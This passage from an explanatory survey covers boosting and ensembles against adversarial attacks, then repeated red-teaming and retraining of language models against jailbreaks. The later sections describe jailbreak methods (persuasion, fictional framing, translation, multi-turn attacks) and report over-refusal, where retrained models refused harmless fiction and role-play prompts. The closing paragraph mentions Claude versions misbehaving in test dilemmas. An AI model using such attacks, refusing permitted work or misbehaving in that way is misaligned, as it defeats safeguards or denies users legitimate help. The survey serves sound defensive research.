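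They also describe a compromise for a learner that can't stay robust at the same radius on the remaining examples. The first classifier is trained to withstand changes within a large radius, the second within half that radius on the remaining examples, and so on. The cascade then withstands larger changes on some examples than on others.

### How a cascade can fail

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) built a cascade of neural networks before the theory existed, in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*. They trained each network only on the images that earlier ones couldn't certify, but they certified at the attacker's radius instead of twice that radius. On CIFAR10, with pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full range, they reported that the cascade lowered the robust error from 46.1 to 36.4 percent but raised the error on unaltered images from 31.7 to 35.9 percent.

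Mangal and colleagues showed that such figures for cascades are not valid. In such a cascade, the first network that certifies an image decides its label, and Wong and colleagues counted the image as safe if that label was correct. But an attacker can alter the image until the certifying network abstains and a later network gives a wrong answer. Or, if an earlier network mislabels the unaltered image but abstains on it, the attacker can push the image further to the wrong side of that network's boundary until the network certifies its wrong label.

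One MNIST cascade had a certified accuracy of 96.33 percent, but an attack built on these weaknesses reduced its actual accuracy to 11.17 percent. The best single network in the cascade had a valid certified accuracy of 95.54 percent. For one CIFAR10 cascade, the attack reduced accuracy from a certified 64.87 percent to 58.15 percent, which was still above the best single network's certified 52.65 percent. Mangal and colleagues write that the cascades were almost always less robust than their best member, but their results show this only for MNIST. All seven CIFAR10 cascades stayed above their best member's certified accuracy, although a stronger attack might have pushed them below it.

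Mangal and colleagues extend their criticism to β-RoBoost, but its theorem still holds. The doubled radius rules out the first kind of attack, since a network that covers an image never abstains on any version of it. The second kind remains possible, and the theorem accounts for it through the ordinary error ε′. The theorem doesn't certify individual images, however. Certifying one would require checking that some network covers the image and that every earlier network gives the unaltered image the same label.

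The same weakness affects the only experiments in the β-RoBoost paper, which use linear classifiers and two rounds. The largest gain was in telling odd from even MNIST digits when the attacker could move an image by a Euclidean distance of 1.0. A single linear classifier had a robust accuracy of 48.1 percent, and the paper reports 70.12 percent for the cascade. At a distance of 0.5, the figures were 73.9 and 80.05 percent.

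The 70.12 percent is an upper limit. The evaluation counts the first classifier's answer as a mistake only if the unaltered image lies more than 1.0 on the wrong side of the boundary. But an attacker can move an image that lies 0.5 on the wrong side to 1.5, where the classifier answers wrongly instead of abstaining. The evaluation passes such images to the second classifier and may count them as correct. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure runs, but not how much robustness it adds.

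### Bias bounties

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) uses a similar arrangement of classifiers to repair errors that people find. In a bias bounty, an organisation rewards outsiders for finding groups on which its model does badly. In this framework, each participant submits a rule that identifies a group and a model that does better on that group. If the organisation accepts the pair, the new model handles that group and the old one handles everything else. Because participants must submit a better model, the organisation can tell that the errors are fixable, which it couldn't tell from a list of mistakes alone.

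Suppose a spam filter errs on 12 percent of all mail. A bounty participant finds that it errs on 30 percent of French messages, which make up 5 percent of the mail, and submits a model that errs on only 10 percent of them. Adopting that model for French messages lowers the overall error by 0.05 × 20 = 1 percentage point. If the organisation accepts only fixes that lower the error by at least 1 point, it can accept at most 12, because the error can't fall below zero. In general, if each fix lowers the error by at least ε, there can be at most 1/ε fixes. β-RoBoost's bound depends only on the logarithm of 1/ε, because each round covers a fixed share of the remaining examples, whereas a bounty fix need only remove a fixed amount of error.

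The organisation has to estimate each improvement on held-out data, and participants could use repeated tests to find pairs that work only on those data. Globus-Harris and colleagues limit this by telling participants only whether a pair passed. Few pairs can pass, so participants learn little about the data. Allowing for estimation errors raises the maximum number of fixes to 2/ε.

The number of held-out examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so a bounty can accept many submissions. But it also grows with the cube of 1/ε, so verifying small improvements with this guarantee takes far more examples. For 1,000 submissions and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives about 700,000 examples if a fix must be worth 10 points, and about 690 million if it must be worth 1 point.

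A new fix can also undo an old one, because groups overlap. The model for French messages may be worse on messages from banks, a group that an earlier participant had repaired. After each accepted fix, the algorithm therefore tests whether any earlier version of the whole model does better on any previously repaired group. If one does better by a large enough margin, the algorithm uses that version for the group again. These repairs count towards the same limit of 2/ε.

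The method works even if no perfect classifier exists. It ends with a model that is close to the best possible one, or at least one that no participant can improve by the required amount. But a bounty measures errors on the organisation's own data, so it can't detect problems with a group missing from those data. An attacker's altered messages will be missing unless someone has collected and labelled them.

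The bound also assumes that the organisation adopts the fixes that pass. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) describes a concern that companies running their own bounties have a conflict of interest and little incentive to act on the results.

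## What has boosting against an attacker achieved on neural networks?

On standard image benchmarks, a boosted group of four or five networks has been about three to five percentage points more accurate under attack than a single network of the same design. Training several networks separately gives most of that gain, and some single networks with a better design or training method perform as well as the boosted group. The main experiments date from 2021 to 2023. They are evidence of what boosting adds, but the best networks today may be far more robust than the ones tested.

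### Fooling several networks at once

A vote protects an image only if no single altered version fools too many of the voters. This is hard to arrange with neural networks, because a counterexample to one often fools others. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) measured this effect on three detectors of altered CIFAR10 images. Counterexamples built to get past one detector also got past another in 18 to 96 percent of cases, depending on the pair. The attack still worked against all three detectors together, when an image was rejected if any of them flagged it. It needed changes about 60 percent larger than for an undefended network, but these were still too small to see.

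He et al. also attacked a group of MNIST classifiers, one covering all ten digits and the others specializing in some of them. For every image they tried, they found an altered version that all the relevant classifiers gave the same wrong label. Neither experiment combined networks that had each been adversarially trained, and later results show that combining such networks does add some robustness.

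Training networks to have different weaknesses doesn't solve the problem either. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, tested three CIFAR10 networks that other researchers had trained this way. Each network was right about 87 percent of the time on images altered to fool one of the others. But when a single attack targeted all three, it could usually find a change that fooled most of them, and their average accuracy fell to 14.88 percent.

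Boosting tries to prevent this by training each new network on the inputs that fool the current group.

### What each new network must get right

The theorems in the earlier sections mostly concern two labels, where a vote needs more than half of its members to be right. With ten labels, 40 percent can be enough, as long as no wrong label gets more than 30. Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale (2021), in *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness*, therefore compare the correct label with one wrong label at a time. Their booster puts weights on pairs (x, y′), where x is a training example and y′ is a wrong label for it. For every weighting, the weak learner must return a classifier h with

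$$\Pr\left[h \text{ withstands every attack on } x\right]-\Pr\left[\text{some attack on } x \text{ makes } h \text{ output } y'\right]\;\ge\;\gamma.$$

The proof turns this into an ordinary boosting problem. For each training example, it lists every wrong label that some permitted alteration can make h output, and it lists the correct label only if h withstands every attack. An existing boosting algorithm for several labels can then use these lists without handling altered inputs. It finds vote weights such that, for every example and every wrong label, the classifiers that withstand all attacks outweigh those that an attacker can push to that label. The correct label therefore wins the vote under any permitted attack.

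With ten labels, checking the condition takes nine searches per example, one for each wrong label. Abernethy and colleagues also give a version that takes one search per example, but it requires each classifier to classify examples carrying more than half of the weight correctly under attack. A CIFAR10 network with 46 percent accuracy under attack on test images may fall short of that even when all images have equal weight. It could still pass, because the theorem concerns training images, on which networks usually do better.

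*Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) requires less of the weak learner. Its algorithm, MRBoost, maximizes the vote's smallest margin over all training examples and permitted alterations, where the margin is the correct label's share of the vote minus the share of the strongest wrong label. The booster also puts weights on individual alterations, each paired with a wrong label. The weak learner only has to return a classifier that outputs the correct label more often than the paired wrong one, by a fixed amount. The classifier doesn't need to withstand every attack on even one example.

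Each of the three spam filters from the first section mislabels a different version of the same message. An attacker can therefore fool any one of them, so the 2021 condition fails when this message has all the weight. MRBoost's condition still holds, because however the attacker randomizes among the three versions, one of the filters is right at least two thirds of the time, as in the six-point example.

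Zhang and colleagues also prove that no boosting scheme can guarantee success under a weaker condition, because any assumption that guarantees a weighted vote with no training counterexamples implies this one. If such a vote exists, the correct label beats every wrong label on every permitted input, so under any weighting, its members favour the correct label on average. At least one member must do as well as the average, and that member satisfies the condition.

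This proof covers only weighted votes, and β-RoBoost's cascade can succeed when no weighted vote does. The cascade in the last section used three filters, with thresholds of 5.8, 6.0 and 4.0. A weighted vote of these filters would have to give the 4.0 filter more than half of the total weight to catch the spam message lowered to 5.1, but less than half to let through the legitimate message raised to 4.9. The cascade classifies both messages correctly.

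### Five rounds instead of 157,000

For CIFAR10 and an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels out of 256, the general bound requires about 157,000 rounds. Abernethy and colleagues ran five, as did Zhang and colleagues. Neither experiment comes close to guaranteeing the removal of every training counterexample, and both procedures simplify the theory in other ways.

Abernethy and colleagues add up the scores that the networks give each label. They train each new network to lower the loss of this sum under attack, starting from the previous network's parameters. A high learning rate at the start of each stage pushes the new network away from its predecessor. On CIFAR10 the first stage takes 10 passes through the data, and the number doubles with each later stage, for a total of 310.

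To save time and memory, they calculate the earlier networks' scores on the unaltered image and let the attacker change only the new network's input. This is a serious departure from the theory. The new network learns which unaltered images were difficult for the earlier networks, but not which alterations fooled them.

The neural version of MRBoost attacks the combined scores of all the networks so far, including the newest, which it is still training, and trains that network on the resulting images. In theory, the booster spreads its weight over all permitted alterations, but in practice it uses only the most damaging one that a gradient search finds for each image.

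Both methods add or average scores instead of counting votes, which can make a group worse than any of its members. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give an example with two classifiers and two inputs. Each classifier is right on a different input, where it favours the correct label by a score of 1, and wrong on the other, where it favours the wrong label by 3. Averaging their scores therefore gives the wrong label on both inputs.

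### Gains over a single larger network

Abernethy and colleagues compared groups of five small networks with one larger, adversarially trained network. All were ResNets, a common design for image recognition, and the number in a ResNet's name is its number of layers. The single network was a ResNet-110 for CIFAR10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The table gives robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labelled correctly under a 20-step attack with ten random restarts.

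| Images | Largest change to a pixel value (levels out of 256) | One larger network | Five ResNet-20s | Five ResNet-32s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 4 | 63.4% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 8 | 46% | 45.6% | 47.4% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 35.4% | 31.2% | 38.1% |
| ImageNet | 8 | 11% | 12.2% | 14% |

The boosted ResNet-20 groups lose three of these four comparisons and the ResNet-32 groups win all four, although the paper describes the boosted groups as better in every case. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 of the full range, the best group reached 93.8 percent, compared with 91.4 percent for a ResNet-110.

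Abernethy and colleagues report that boosting took a fraction of the training time, because small networks train faster. But the classifier has to run all five networks on every image after release. They also acknowledge that the five ResNet-32s are a little larger in total than the ResNet-110, and that the ImageNet groups are much larger than the ResNet-50. Some of the ImageNet gain may be due to size.

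Zhang and colleagues controlled for model size on CIFAR10 by comparing five ResNet-18s, which have 55.9 million parameters in total, with a single ResNet-152, which has slightly more. The attacker could again change each pixel value by 8 levels.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One ResNet-152 | 52.32% |
| Five ResNet-18s trained jointly as one network | 51.73% |
| Five ResNet-18s, best version of the 2021 method | 53.28% |
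| Five ResNet-18s, MRBoost | 54.42% |

Only part of MRBoost's 2.1-point lead over the ResNet-152 comes from boosting. MRBoost also uses a new loss function that explicitly pushes down the scores of wrong labels. The larger networks in the comparison were trained without this loss, which raised the robust accuracy of a single ResNet-18 from 50.95 to 51.86 percent. The 2021 method uses the standard loss, so it gives a cleaner comparison, with a lead of 1.0 point over the ResNet-152 and 1.6 points over the five jointly trained networks.

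A stronger attack might change these differences. Zhang and colleagues measured the groups with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. They also tested a set of single networks with AutoAttack, and most scored three to five points lower, though one fell from 61.79 to 44.22 percent.

### Picking one network at random

A developer can avoid running every network in an ensemble by picking one at random for each input. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot and colleagues, 2020) proposed boosted adversarial training, which uses two networks. The first goes through adversarial training, and the second then trains on the first one's counterexamples. For each new image, the classifier picks one of the two networks at random, with fixed probabilities. The attacker knows both networks and the probabilities, but must choose the altered image before the classifier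 picks.

The method's large apparent gains in robustness disappeared under stronger attacks. In the 2022 tests by Dbouk and Shanbhag, a pair of ResNet-18s had a robust accuracy of 61.61 percent on CIFAR10 under the attack researchers normally used for such pairs, compared with 51.73 percent for the first network alone. Under a better attack, the pair's accuracy fell to 47.43 percent, making it less robust than the first network. The same happened with four other network designs. Zhang and colleagues independently broke the method with an attack that cut its accuracy from 60.72 to 37.37 percent.

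The usual attack failed because it followed the average of the two networks' gradients. Suppose an attacker can move a point by a distance of 1. The first classifier changes its answer if the point moves 0.9 east, and the second if it moves 0.9 north, so the attacker can fool either one. The average direction is north-east, and moving a distance of 1 that way covers only 0.71 in each direction, which fools neither. The new attack considers the networks one at a time and keeps a change only if the average accuracy doesn't rise.

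In 2023, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out when a random choice can help. Let η₁ and η₂ be the robust risks of two networks, and let p be the share of examples on which an attacker can fool either network, but not both with the same alteration. If the classifier picks each network half of the time, the attacker's success rate is

$$\frac{\eta_1+\eta_2-p}{2}.$$

The average of η₁ and η₂ treats the attacker as always succeeding on the examples in p, but the attacker succeeds on them only half of the time, so the formula subtracts p/2. The random choice beats the better network exactly when p is larger than the difference between η₁ and η₂. In boosted adversarial training, the attacker can fool the second network on practically every image, so η₂ is practically 1. For the ResNet-18 pair, η₁ is about 0.48, so the difference is about 0.52. Since p includes only examples on which the first network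 is vulnerable, it can't exceed η₁, and no choice of probabilities could have made this pair better than its first network.

The second network was so weak because it never trained against attacks on itself. BARRE, the boosting algorithm that Dbouk and Shanbhag proposed in 2023, corrects this by training each new network on images that fool the current random mixture, which includes the new network. Each new network starts as a copy of the previous one, and the algorithm recalculates the best probabilities for choosing each network every few passes through the data. Training with the strongest available attack made the result worse, so Dbouk and Shanbhag trained with a weaker one and kept the strongest for testing.

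With four ResNet-18s, BARRE reached a robust accuracy of 52.13 percent on CIFAR10, compared with 48.72 percent for a single network. MRBoost reached 52.15 percent by running all four of its networks on every image. BARRE nearly matched that robustness with a quarter of the computation per image, although the developer still has to train and store four networks.

The formula can also be used to estimate how much the networks' weaknesses overlap. BARRE's first two ResNet-18s had robust risks of 51.28 and 53.52 percent, and their random mixture had a risk of 49.49 percent, which implies that p is only about 6 percent. On nearly all the images where both networks were vulnerable, the attacker could fool them with the same alteration. If no alteration had fooled more than one of the four networks, their mixture could have had a risk as low as 14 percent, instead of the measured 47.87.

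These figures also assume that the attacker gets one try per image. If the classifier draws a new network for every submission, a spammer can resend the same altered message until the draw picks a network that it fools. With enough tries, the group is no more robust than its weakest member. For BARRE's four ResNet-18s, that is at most 43.09 percent, well below the accuracy of the first network alone.

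Randomness may be more useful against an attacker who can't see inside the classifier and has to find its decision boundary by trial and error. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, train classifiers on different subsets of the input features and answer each query with a random selection of these classifiers. On synthetic data, they report that the method increases the number of queries an attack needs, though an attack may need more queries even when there are just as many counterexamples to find. The method isn't boosting, because no classifier trains on the errors of the others.

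### Boosting compared with separate training

The most informative comparison in the BARRE paper is with groups of networks trained without boosting. Dbouk and Shanbhag gave each network ordinary adversarial training from a different random starting point, then picked among the networks in a group at random. The groups had four networks for ResNet-18 and five for the other two designs, and attackers could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels.

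| Images | Network design | One network | Trained separately | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ResNet-20 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| CIFAR10 | MobileNetV1 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 17.69% | 19.65% | 21.11% |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV1 | 23.45% | 25.74% | 27.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 24.15% | 26.73% | 26.93% |

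Training the networks separately accounts for 56 to 93 percent of BARRE's gain over one network. Boosting adds the rest, 0.2 to 1.8 points. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone is about half a point for each score, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. But BARRE scored higher in all six comparisons, which suggests a real but small advantage.

The gain is small partly because boosting weakens the later networks. BARRE's four ResNet-18s, each tested alone on CIFAR10, had robust accuracies of 48.72, 46.48, 45.86 and 43.09 percent. The separately trained networks all scored between 48 and 49 percent. Each new boosted network is better at the images that fool the group but easier to fool by itself. This resembles the shrinking edge that Freund and Schapire expected in ordinary boosting. With MobileNetV1, MRBoost's fifth network fell to 33.40 percent, and its probability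 in the best random mixture of the five was zero.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that boosted groups can outperform larger single networks, but Dbouk and Shanbhag argue that a developer could match MRBoost's robustness, with the same computation, by training a larger single network. The answer depends on which larger network is used, and the ResNet-152 was a rather weak choice for comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, a single WideResNet-34-10, which has fewer but wider layers, reached 54.12 percent with ordinary adversarial training, almost as much as MRBoost's five ResNet-18s under the same attack. It reached 57.37 percent with a training method that also perturbs the network's parameters.

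These results give little reason to choose boosting over a better single network, at least with so few rounds. They don't contradict the theorems, since nobody has shown that adversarial training meets the weak-learning condition on every weighting. The theorems are also about training images, while these experiments measure performance on test images and keep the version of each network that did best before robust overfitting set in.

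### Classifiers for which the worst attack can be calculated

Every robust accuracy above depends on how good the attack was. For some simpler classifiers, a program can calculate the worst attack exactly. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) applied boosting to such classifiers. The simplest are decision stumps, which each compare one input feature with a threshold.

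Suppose a message has a score of 6.1 and contains 9 capitalized words, and an attacker can change each number by up to 1. Of three stumps, the first votes "spam" if the score is above 5.5, the second if the score is above 4.5, and the third if there are more than 7 capitalized words. Their weights are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Lowering the score to 5.1 flips only the first stump, so the two score stumps together contribute at least −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1. The number of capitalized words can't fall below 8, so the third stump always contributes 0.4. The total is therefore at least 0.3 in favour of "spam", so no permitted change can get the message past the classifier.

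The worst attack on boosted stumps is easy to calculate because each stump reads one feature and the attacker can change each feature independently. The program finds the worst value of each feature separately and adds up the results. For a CIFAR10 image, it checks at most 3,072 × 17 = 52,224 options instead of 17^3072 combinations. Boosted stumps therefore have the perfect attack oracle that neural networks lack, for both training and testing the final classifier.

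Larger decision trees are harder to check, because one tree can read several features and two trees may need conflicting changes to the same feature. A program can still find each tree's worst output separately and add these up. If the total favours the correct label, the image is safe, but otherwise an attack may or may not exist.

Certification can also measure the robustness of boosted neural networks without relying on an attack program. Abernethy and colleagues boosted networks that label many noisy copies of an image and output the most common answer. This method gives a certified distance for each image. On CIFAR10, they compared a boosted group of five ResNet-32s with a single ResNet-110 at nine distances. The group's certified accuracy ranged from 0.6 points below the single network's to 2.1 points above.

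## Do repeated rounds of attack and retraining make language models safer?

Repeated rounds of attack and retraining have made language models harder to attack, even for some attack programs not used in the training, but none of the models became secure. In the 2026 experiment with the most demanding test, an unfamiliar attacker succeeded on 65 to 100 percent of harmful requests before the rounds and on 17 to 43 percent afterwards. Some models also refused more harmless requests than before.

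### The loop on a language model

A language model can be treated as a classifier that labels each request "answer" or "refuse". The perturbation set of a harmful request contains every rewording that still asks for the same help, and a counterexample is a rewording that the model answers. An attack program, usually another language model, searches for counterexamples. The developer pairs each one it finds with a refusal, trains the model on these pairs, and attacks the new version. Some developers instead update a filter that screens the requests sent to the model, without retraining the model itself.

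Nobody can list every rewording of a request or certify that none of them works as an attack, so there is no perfect attack oracle. The labels are uncertain too, because another model usually assigns them and rewording a harmful request can make it legitimate.

Repeated attack and retraining also lacks most of the parts of boosting. As in adversarial training, each version of the model replaces the last, so the versions don't vote. Training usually gives every successful attack the same weight, and developers don't measure an edge in each round. Boosting's bound on the number of rounds therefore doesn't apply, and nobody has proved that ten rounds leave a model safer than one.

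A model could withstand every attack by refusing everything, so developers also test it on harmless requests. Most of the 2026 studies use XSTest, a set of 250 prompts that sound harmful but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

### When the attackers were people

The loop predates today's chatbots. Early versions used people as attackers and focused on natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes three rounds in which people wrote statements to fool the current model and the researchers trained the next model on the results. The models became more robust, and each round produced a harder test set than the last. Training on the new data also gave the best results at the time on existing benchmarks for the task.

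*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) extended this to 20 rounds and added two comparisons. In each round, crowd workers wrote 550 statements about the same ten passages under each of three conditions. They worked without a model, tried to fool a model that never changed, or tried to fool one that the researchers kept updating. The workers fooled the fixed model at a roughly constant rate, but fooled the updated model less and less often. Their steady success against the fixed model suggests that the decline happened because the updated model improved, not because the workers got worse at the task.

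The researchers stopped after 20 rounds because performance on their validation data had begun to level off. By then they had collected 11,000 statements per condition for just ten passages, including some they later discarded because the labels were disputed.

### Four loops from 2026

The simplest of the recent experiments, *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), changes a filter's rules after each successful attack and never retrains a model. At first, the filter stopped none of the attacks. By the fourth round it stopped 45 percent, and the attacker needed an average of 11.09 turns to succeed, up from 1.50. The attacker was the same program in every round, restarted without memory of earlier rounds.

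Huang and colleagues also tested the filter on fixed prompts from four outside benchmarks. On one benchmark, it stopped 96 percent of the prompts before the first round and 99 percent after the last. That initial filter had stopped none of the attacks aimed at it, so the fixed prompts again overstated the strength of a defence.

*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker as well as the defender. The attacker learns to rewrite harmful requests through reinforcement learning, earning a high reward only if the defender answers and the answer still serves the original request. The defender, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then trains on the successful rewrites.

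They tested the defender against five attack methods that neither model had seen in training. The table gives a harm score from 0 to 1, averaged over two sets of 100 requests. A refusal scores 0, and an answer scores higher if it is specific and convincing.

| Attack method | Original model | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in response to refusals | 0.667 | 0.508 | 0.346 | 0.248 |
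| Branching search over rewrites | 0.538 | 0.270 | 0.132 | 0.086 |
| Evolutionary search | 0.564 | 0.216 | 0.099 | 0.060 |
| Persuasion | 0.559 | 0.270 | 0.144 | 0.093 |
| Translation | 0.066 | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Mean of all five | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |

The defender improved against four of the five methods, so it had learned more than its own attacker's phrasing. It improved least, in relative terms, against the method that rewrites requests in response to refusals. After three iterations, it still gave that attacker some kind of answer more than half the time, although the answers were less useful than before.

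Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, reported the steepest decline. Their attack program builds each request from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and picks components more often if they have worked before. This resembles boosting, but the weights guide the search for failures instead of setting how much each failure counts in training. The program searches for failures in both the language model and its reward model, a second network that scores answers during training. Liang and colleagues repair the reward model first, because one that gives harmful answers high scores would train the language model to produce them.

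The program found failures in 63.5 percent of attempts before the repair and 4.3 percent in a second round after it. Liang and colleagues don't describe a new attacker for the second round, so the 4.3 percent probably comes from the same attacker that found the examples used in the repair. They note that the method isn't designed to stop some other kinds of jailbreak. The model also improved on fixed benchmarks. Its share of safe answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 75 to 95 percent.

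The best evidence of protection against a new attacker comes from *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In each round, three programs attack the current model, and an automated researcher tries different ways of training on the successful attacks. The new version replaces the old one only if attacks succeed less often on a validation set, and if its scores for answering harmless requests and following instructions stay within three points of the original model's.

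The final test used X-Teaming, an attack in which several language models plan a conversation and adapt it over up to seven turns. X-Teaming was not one of the three training attacks and was not used to choose the updates. The table shows the attack's success rate on 159 harmful tasks and the share of XSTest prompts that each model answered.

| Model | Accepted rounds | X-Teaming success, before | After | XSTest prompts answered, before | After |
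|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 80.50% | 16.98% | 96.0% | 98.8% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 100.00% | 27.67% | 96.0% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 98.74% | 37.74% | 96.4% | 98.4% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 64.78% | 43.40% | 88.4% | 85.6% |

X-Teaming succeeded on 57 to 85 percent of the tasks against four leading models from earlier in 2026, so the retrained models resisted it better than these much better-known systems. Zheng and colleagues also report large gains against another unfamiliar attack, H-CoT. These gains are weaker evidence because the same 50 H-CoT requests were also used to help choose some of the updates.

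Zheng and colleagues give X-Teaming results only for the original and final models, so it is unclear how much the later rounds added. They may have helped DeepSeek, whose three rounds all used a training method modelled on A3, an earlier automated procedure. X-Teaming's success rate was 57.23 percent after training with A3 alone and 37.74 percent after the three rounds, though some of that difference may come from the choice of training attacks.

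For all four models, the loop ended when no candidate for the next round passed the checks. This can happen while a model still has weaknesses. When attacks on the ordinary validation set succeed less than 5 percent of the time, the loop measures progress on the 50 H-CoT requests instead. DeepSeek's final version had no failures on those requests, so probably no update could have counted as an improvement, even though X-Teaming still succeeded more than a third of the time. A harder validation set might have kept the loop going.

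In *Safin-1.5*, Zheng, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to a modified version of Safin-1, apparently for one round. X-Teaming's success rate was 32.08 percent against the resulting model, compared with 64.78 percent against Safin-1. The whole improvement can't be attributed to the ReSI round, because the modifications and other training came before it.

### The price in refused requests

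Whether the loop makes a model too cautious depends on the model and on the harmless examples in its training data. In the experiment with the rule-based filter, false alarms stayed near zero. The ReSI models' scores on 250 XSTest prompts changed by less than three points in either direction, although 50 of those prompts had also been used to select the updates.

After the first iteration, the CHASE defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests but fully answered only 44.4 percent of the XSTest prompts. Its refusals were concentrated on fiction and role play. It answered 96 percent of harmless questions about public figures' privacy but only 8 percent of those set in games or stories. Markasserithodi and colleagues point out that real jailbreaks often use fictional settings, so the defender had learned a useful warning sign but applied it too broadly. Its score on a general test of conversation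 also fell, from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. The researchers report these results only for the first iteration, so it is unclear whether the safer third version refuses even more.

In ARES, wrong refusals on XSTest rose from 7 to 10 percent when the training data included harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Without these requests, wrong refusals reached 19 percent, while the safety score on one benchmark rose only from 97 to 99 percent. Liang and colleagues argue that removing the last 4.3 percent of failures would typically make the model much too cautious, because many of those cases are ambiguous. The comparison is consistent with their argument, but they didn't test it by training a model to remove the remaining failures and counting its refusals.

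Safin-1.5 lost more helpfulness during the ReSI step. The share of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts it answered fell from 95.2 to 86.8 percent, so it failed to answer 33 prompts instead of 12. The four leading models in the same comparison answered 98.8 to 100 percent. ReSI is supposed to reject updates that cause a large decline, but by default it checks only 50 of these prompts. With so few, one extra refusal changes the score by two points, and the check can easily miss a real decline.

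Huang and colleagues found a related problem when they used their loop to repair ten security flaws in a web application. A comparison system without the adversarial rounds stopped attacks by breaking the application in up to 60 percent of cases. The repair program broke nothing when it had the attacker's reports. Ten flaws are a small sample, but the result suggests that a precise counterexample can lead to a narrower repair than a general instruction to make the system safe.

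### An attacker that repeats itself

Retraining can only fix the weaknesses the attacker finds, and an attacker rewarded only for success gets no extra reward for finding a second one. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how much variety the attacks lose when an attacker and a defender train against each other. Each of the three runs had 12 rounds, with two attacker updates and one defender update per round. The measure of variety was the average distance between attacks written for the same request, calculated with a program that places similar texts close together.

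By the end, this distance had fallen to between 61 and 63 percent of its value for the untrained attacker. The attacks had also become longer, which affects the measure. For attacks of similar length, the figure was between 68 and 72 percent.

The attacker had also come to rely on fewer approaches. Hypothetical and fictional framing accounted for 14.4 percent of successful attacks over the first three attacker updates and 63.2 percent over the last three. At the last update, its share was 79 percent in the first run but 32 percent in the third.

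A developer who tracked only the success rate could miss this narrowing, because the rate kept rising while the defender received more and more examples that taught it the same thing. Boosting avoids this problem by keeping a weight on every permitted input.

Tava's evidence is limited. The measurements come from 26 requests, and Tava did not use the separate test sets and decided when to stop after seeing most of the results. No comparison run used a fixed defender, so training the attacker and defender together may not be the cause. Variety rose at first in two of the runs, so a check after the first few rounds would have found nothing wrong.

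### Repairs that come undone

Retraining can undo an earlier repair or create a new weakness. The CHASE defender, for example, became worse at handling translated requests. On one of the two test sets, the original model refused 92 percent of them, but the refusal rate fell to 77 percent after the first round of attack and retraining. Two more rounds raised it only to 79 percent, probably because the training attacker had no reason to use translation. The defender's answers did contain little harmful detail.

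Harmful knowledge can also return without an attack. The *Safin-1.5* team used a standard method to suppress Safin-1's knowledge of hazardous biology, which lowered its score on a multiple-choice test from 82.6 to 56.9 percent. Ordinary further training brought the score back to 81.7 percent. For Safin-1.5, the team therefore moved such knowledge into separate parts of the network and deleted those parts before release. Safin-1.5's score rose only from 36.2 to 40.8 percent after the same amount of further training.

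Another possible sign of forgetting is weak. Safin-1.5 failed on five of 400 HarmBench requests, compared with one for Safin-1. But the modified model already failed on four before the ReSI round, so the round may have added only one failure.

One remedy is to keep training on old attacks. In DeepSeek's third round, a fifth of the training examples came from earlier safety training. Another is to save every successful attack and test each new version on all of them, as Huang and colleagues did. Their later filters stopped more attacks from every round. Such consistent improvement is easier with a growing set of rules than with a neural network, where one update can change the response to any request. Testing on saved attacks would also catch failures like the public DeepSeek jailbreak that FAR.AI found still worked on the next version.

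### Repairs that stay local

Training on one kind of attack may give little protection against the others. Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated their first iteration but replaced their attacker's varied rewrites with examples from a single attack method, which rewrites requests in response to refusals. Against that method, the new defender's harm scores on the two test sets were 87 and 72 percent lower than the original defender's. Against branching search, they were only 9 and 13 percent lower. Against persuasion, one score was 8 percent lower and the other was 1 percent higher.

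Averaged over all five methods, this defender's harm score fell by 28.6 percent, compared with 43.2 percent for the defender trained on varied rewrites. A developer who attacked the first defender again with only the same method would still conclude that one round had solved most of the problem. The defender trained on varied rewrites did much worse against that method, where its scores fell by only 28 and 20 percent.

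Kutasov and colleagues found a similar problem with a different kind of misbehaviour in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They tested older versions of Anthropic's Claude by putting them in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training the models on similar dilemmas improved their test scores but not their behaviour in separate audits. Training them to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, reduced their misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

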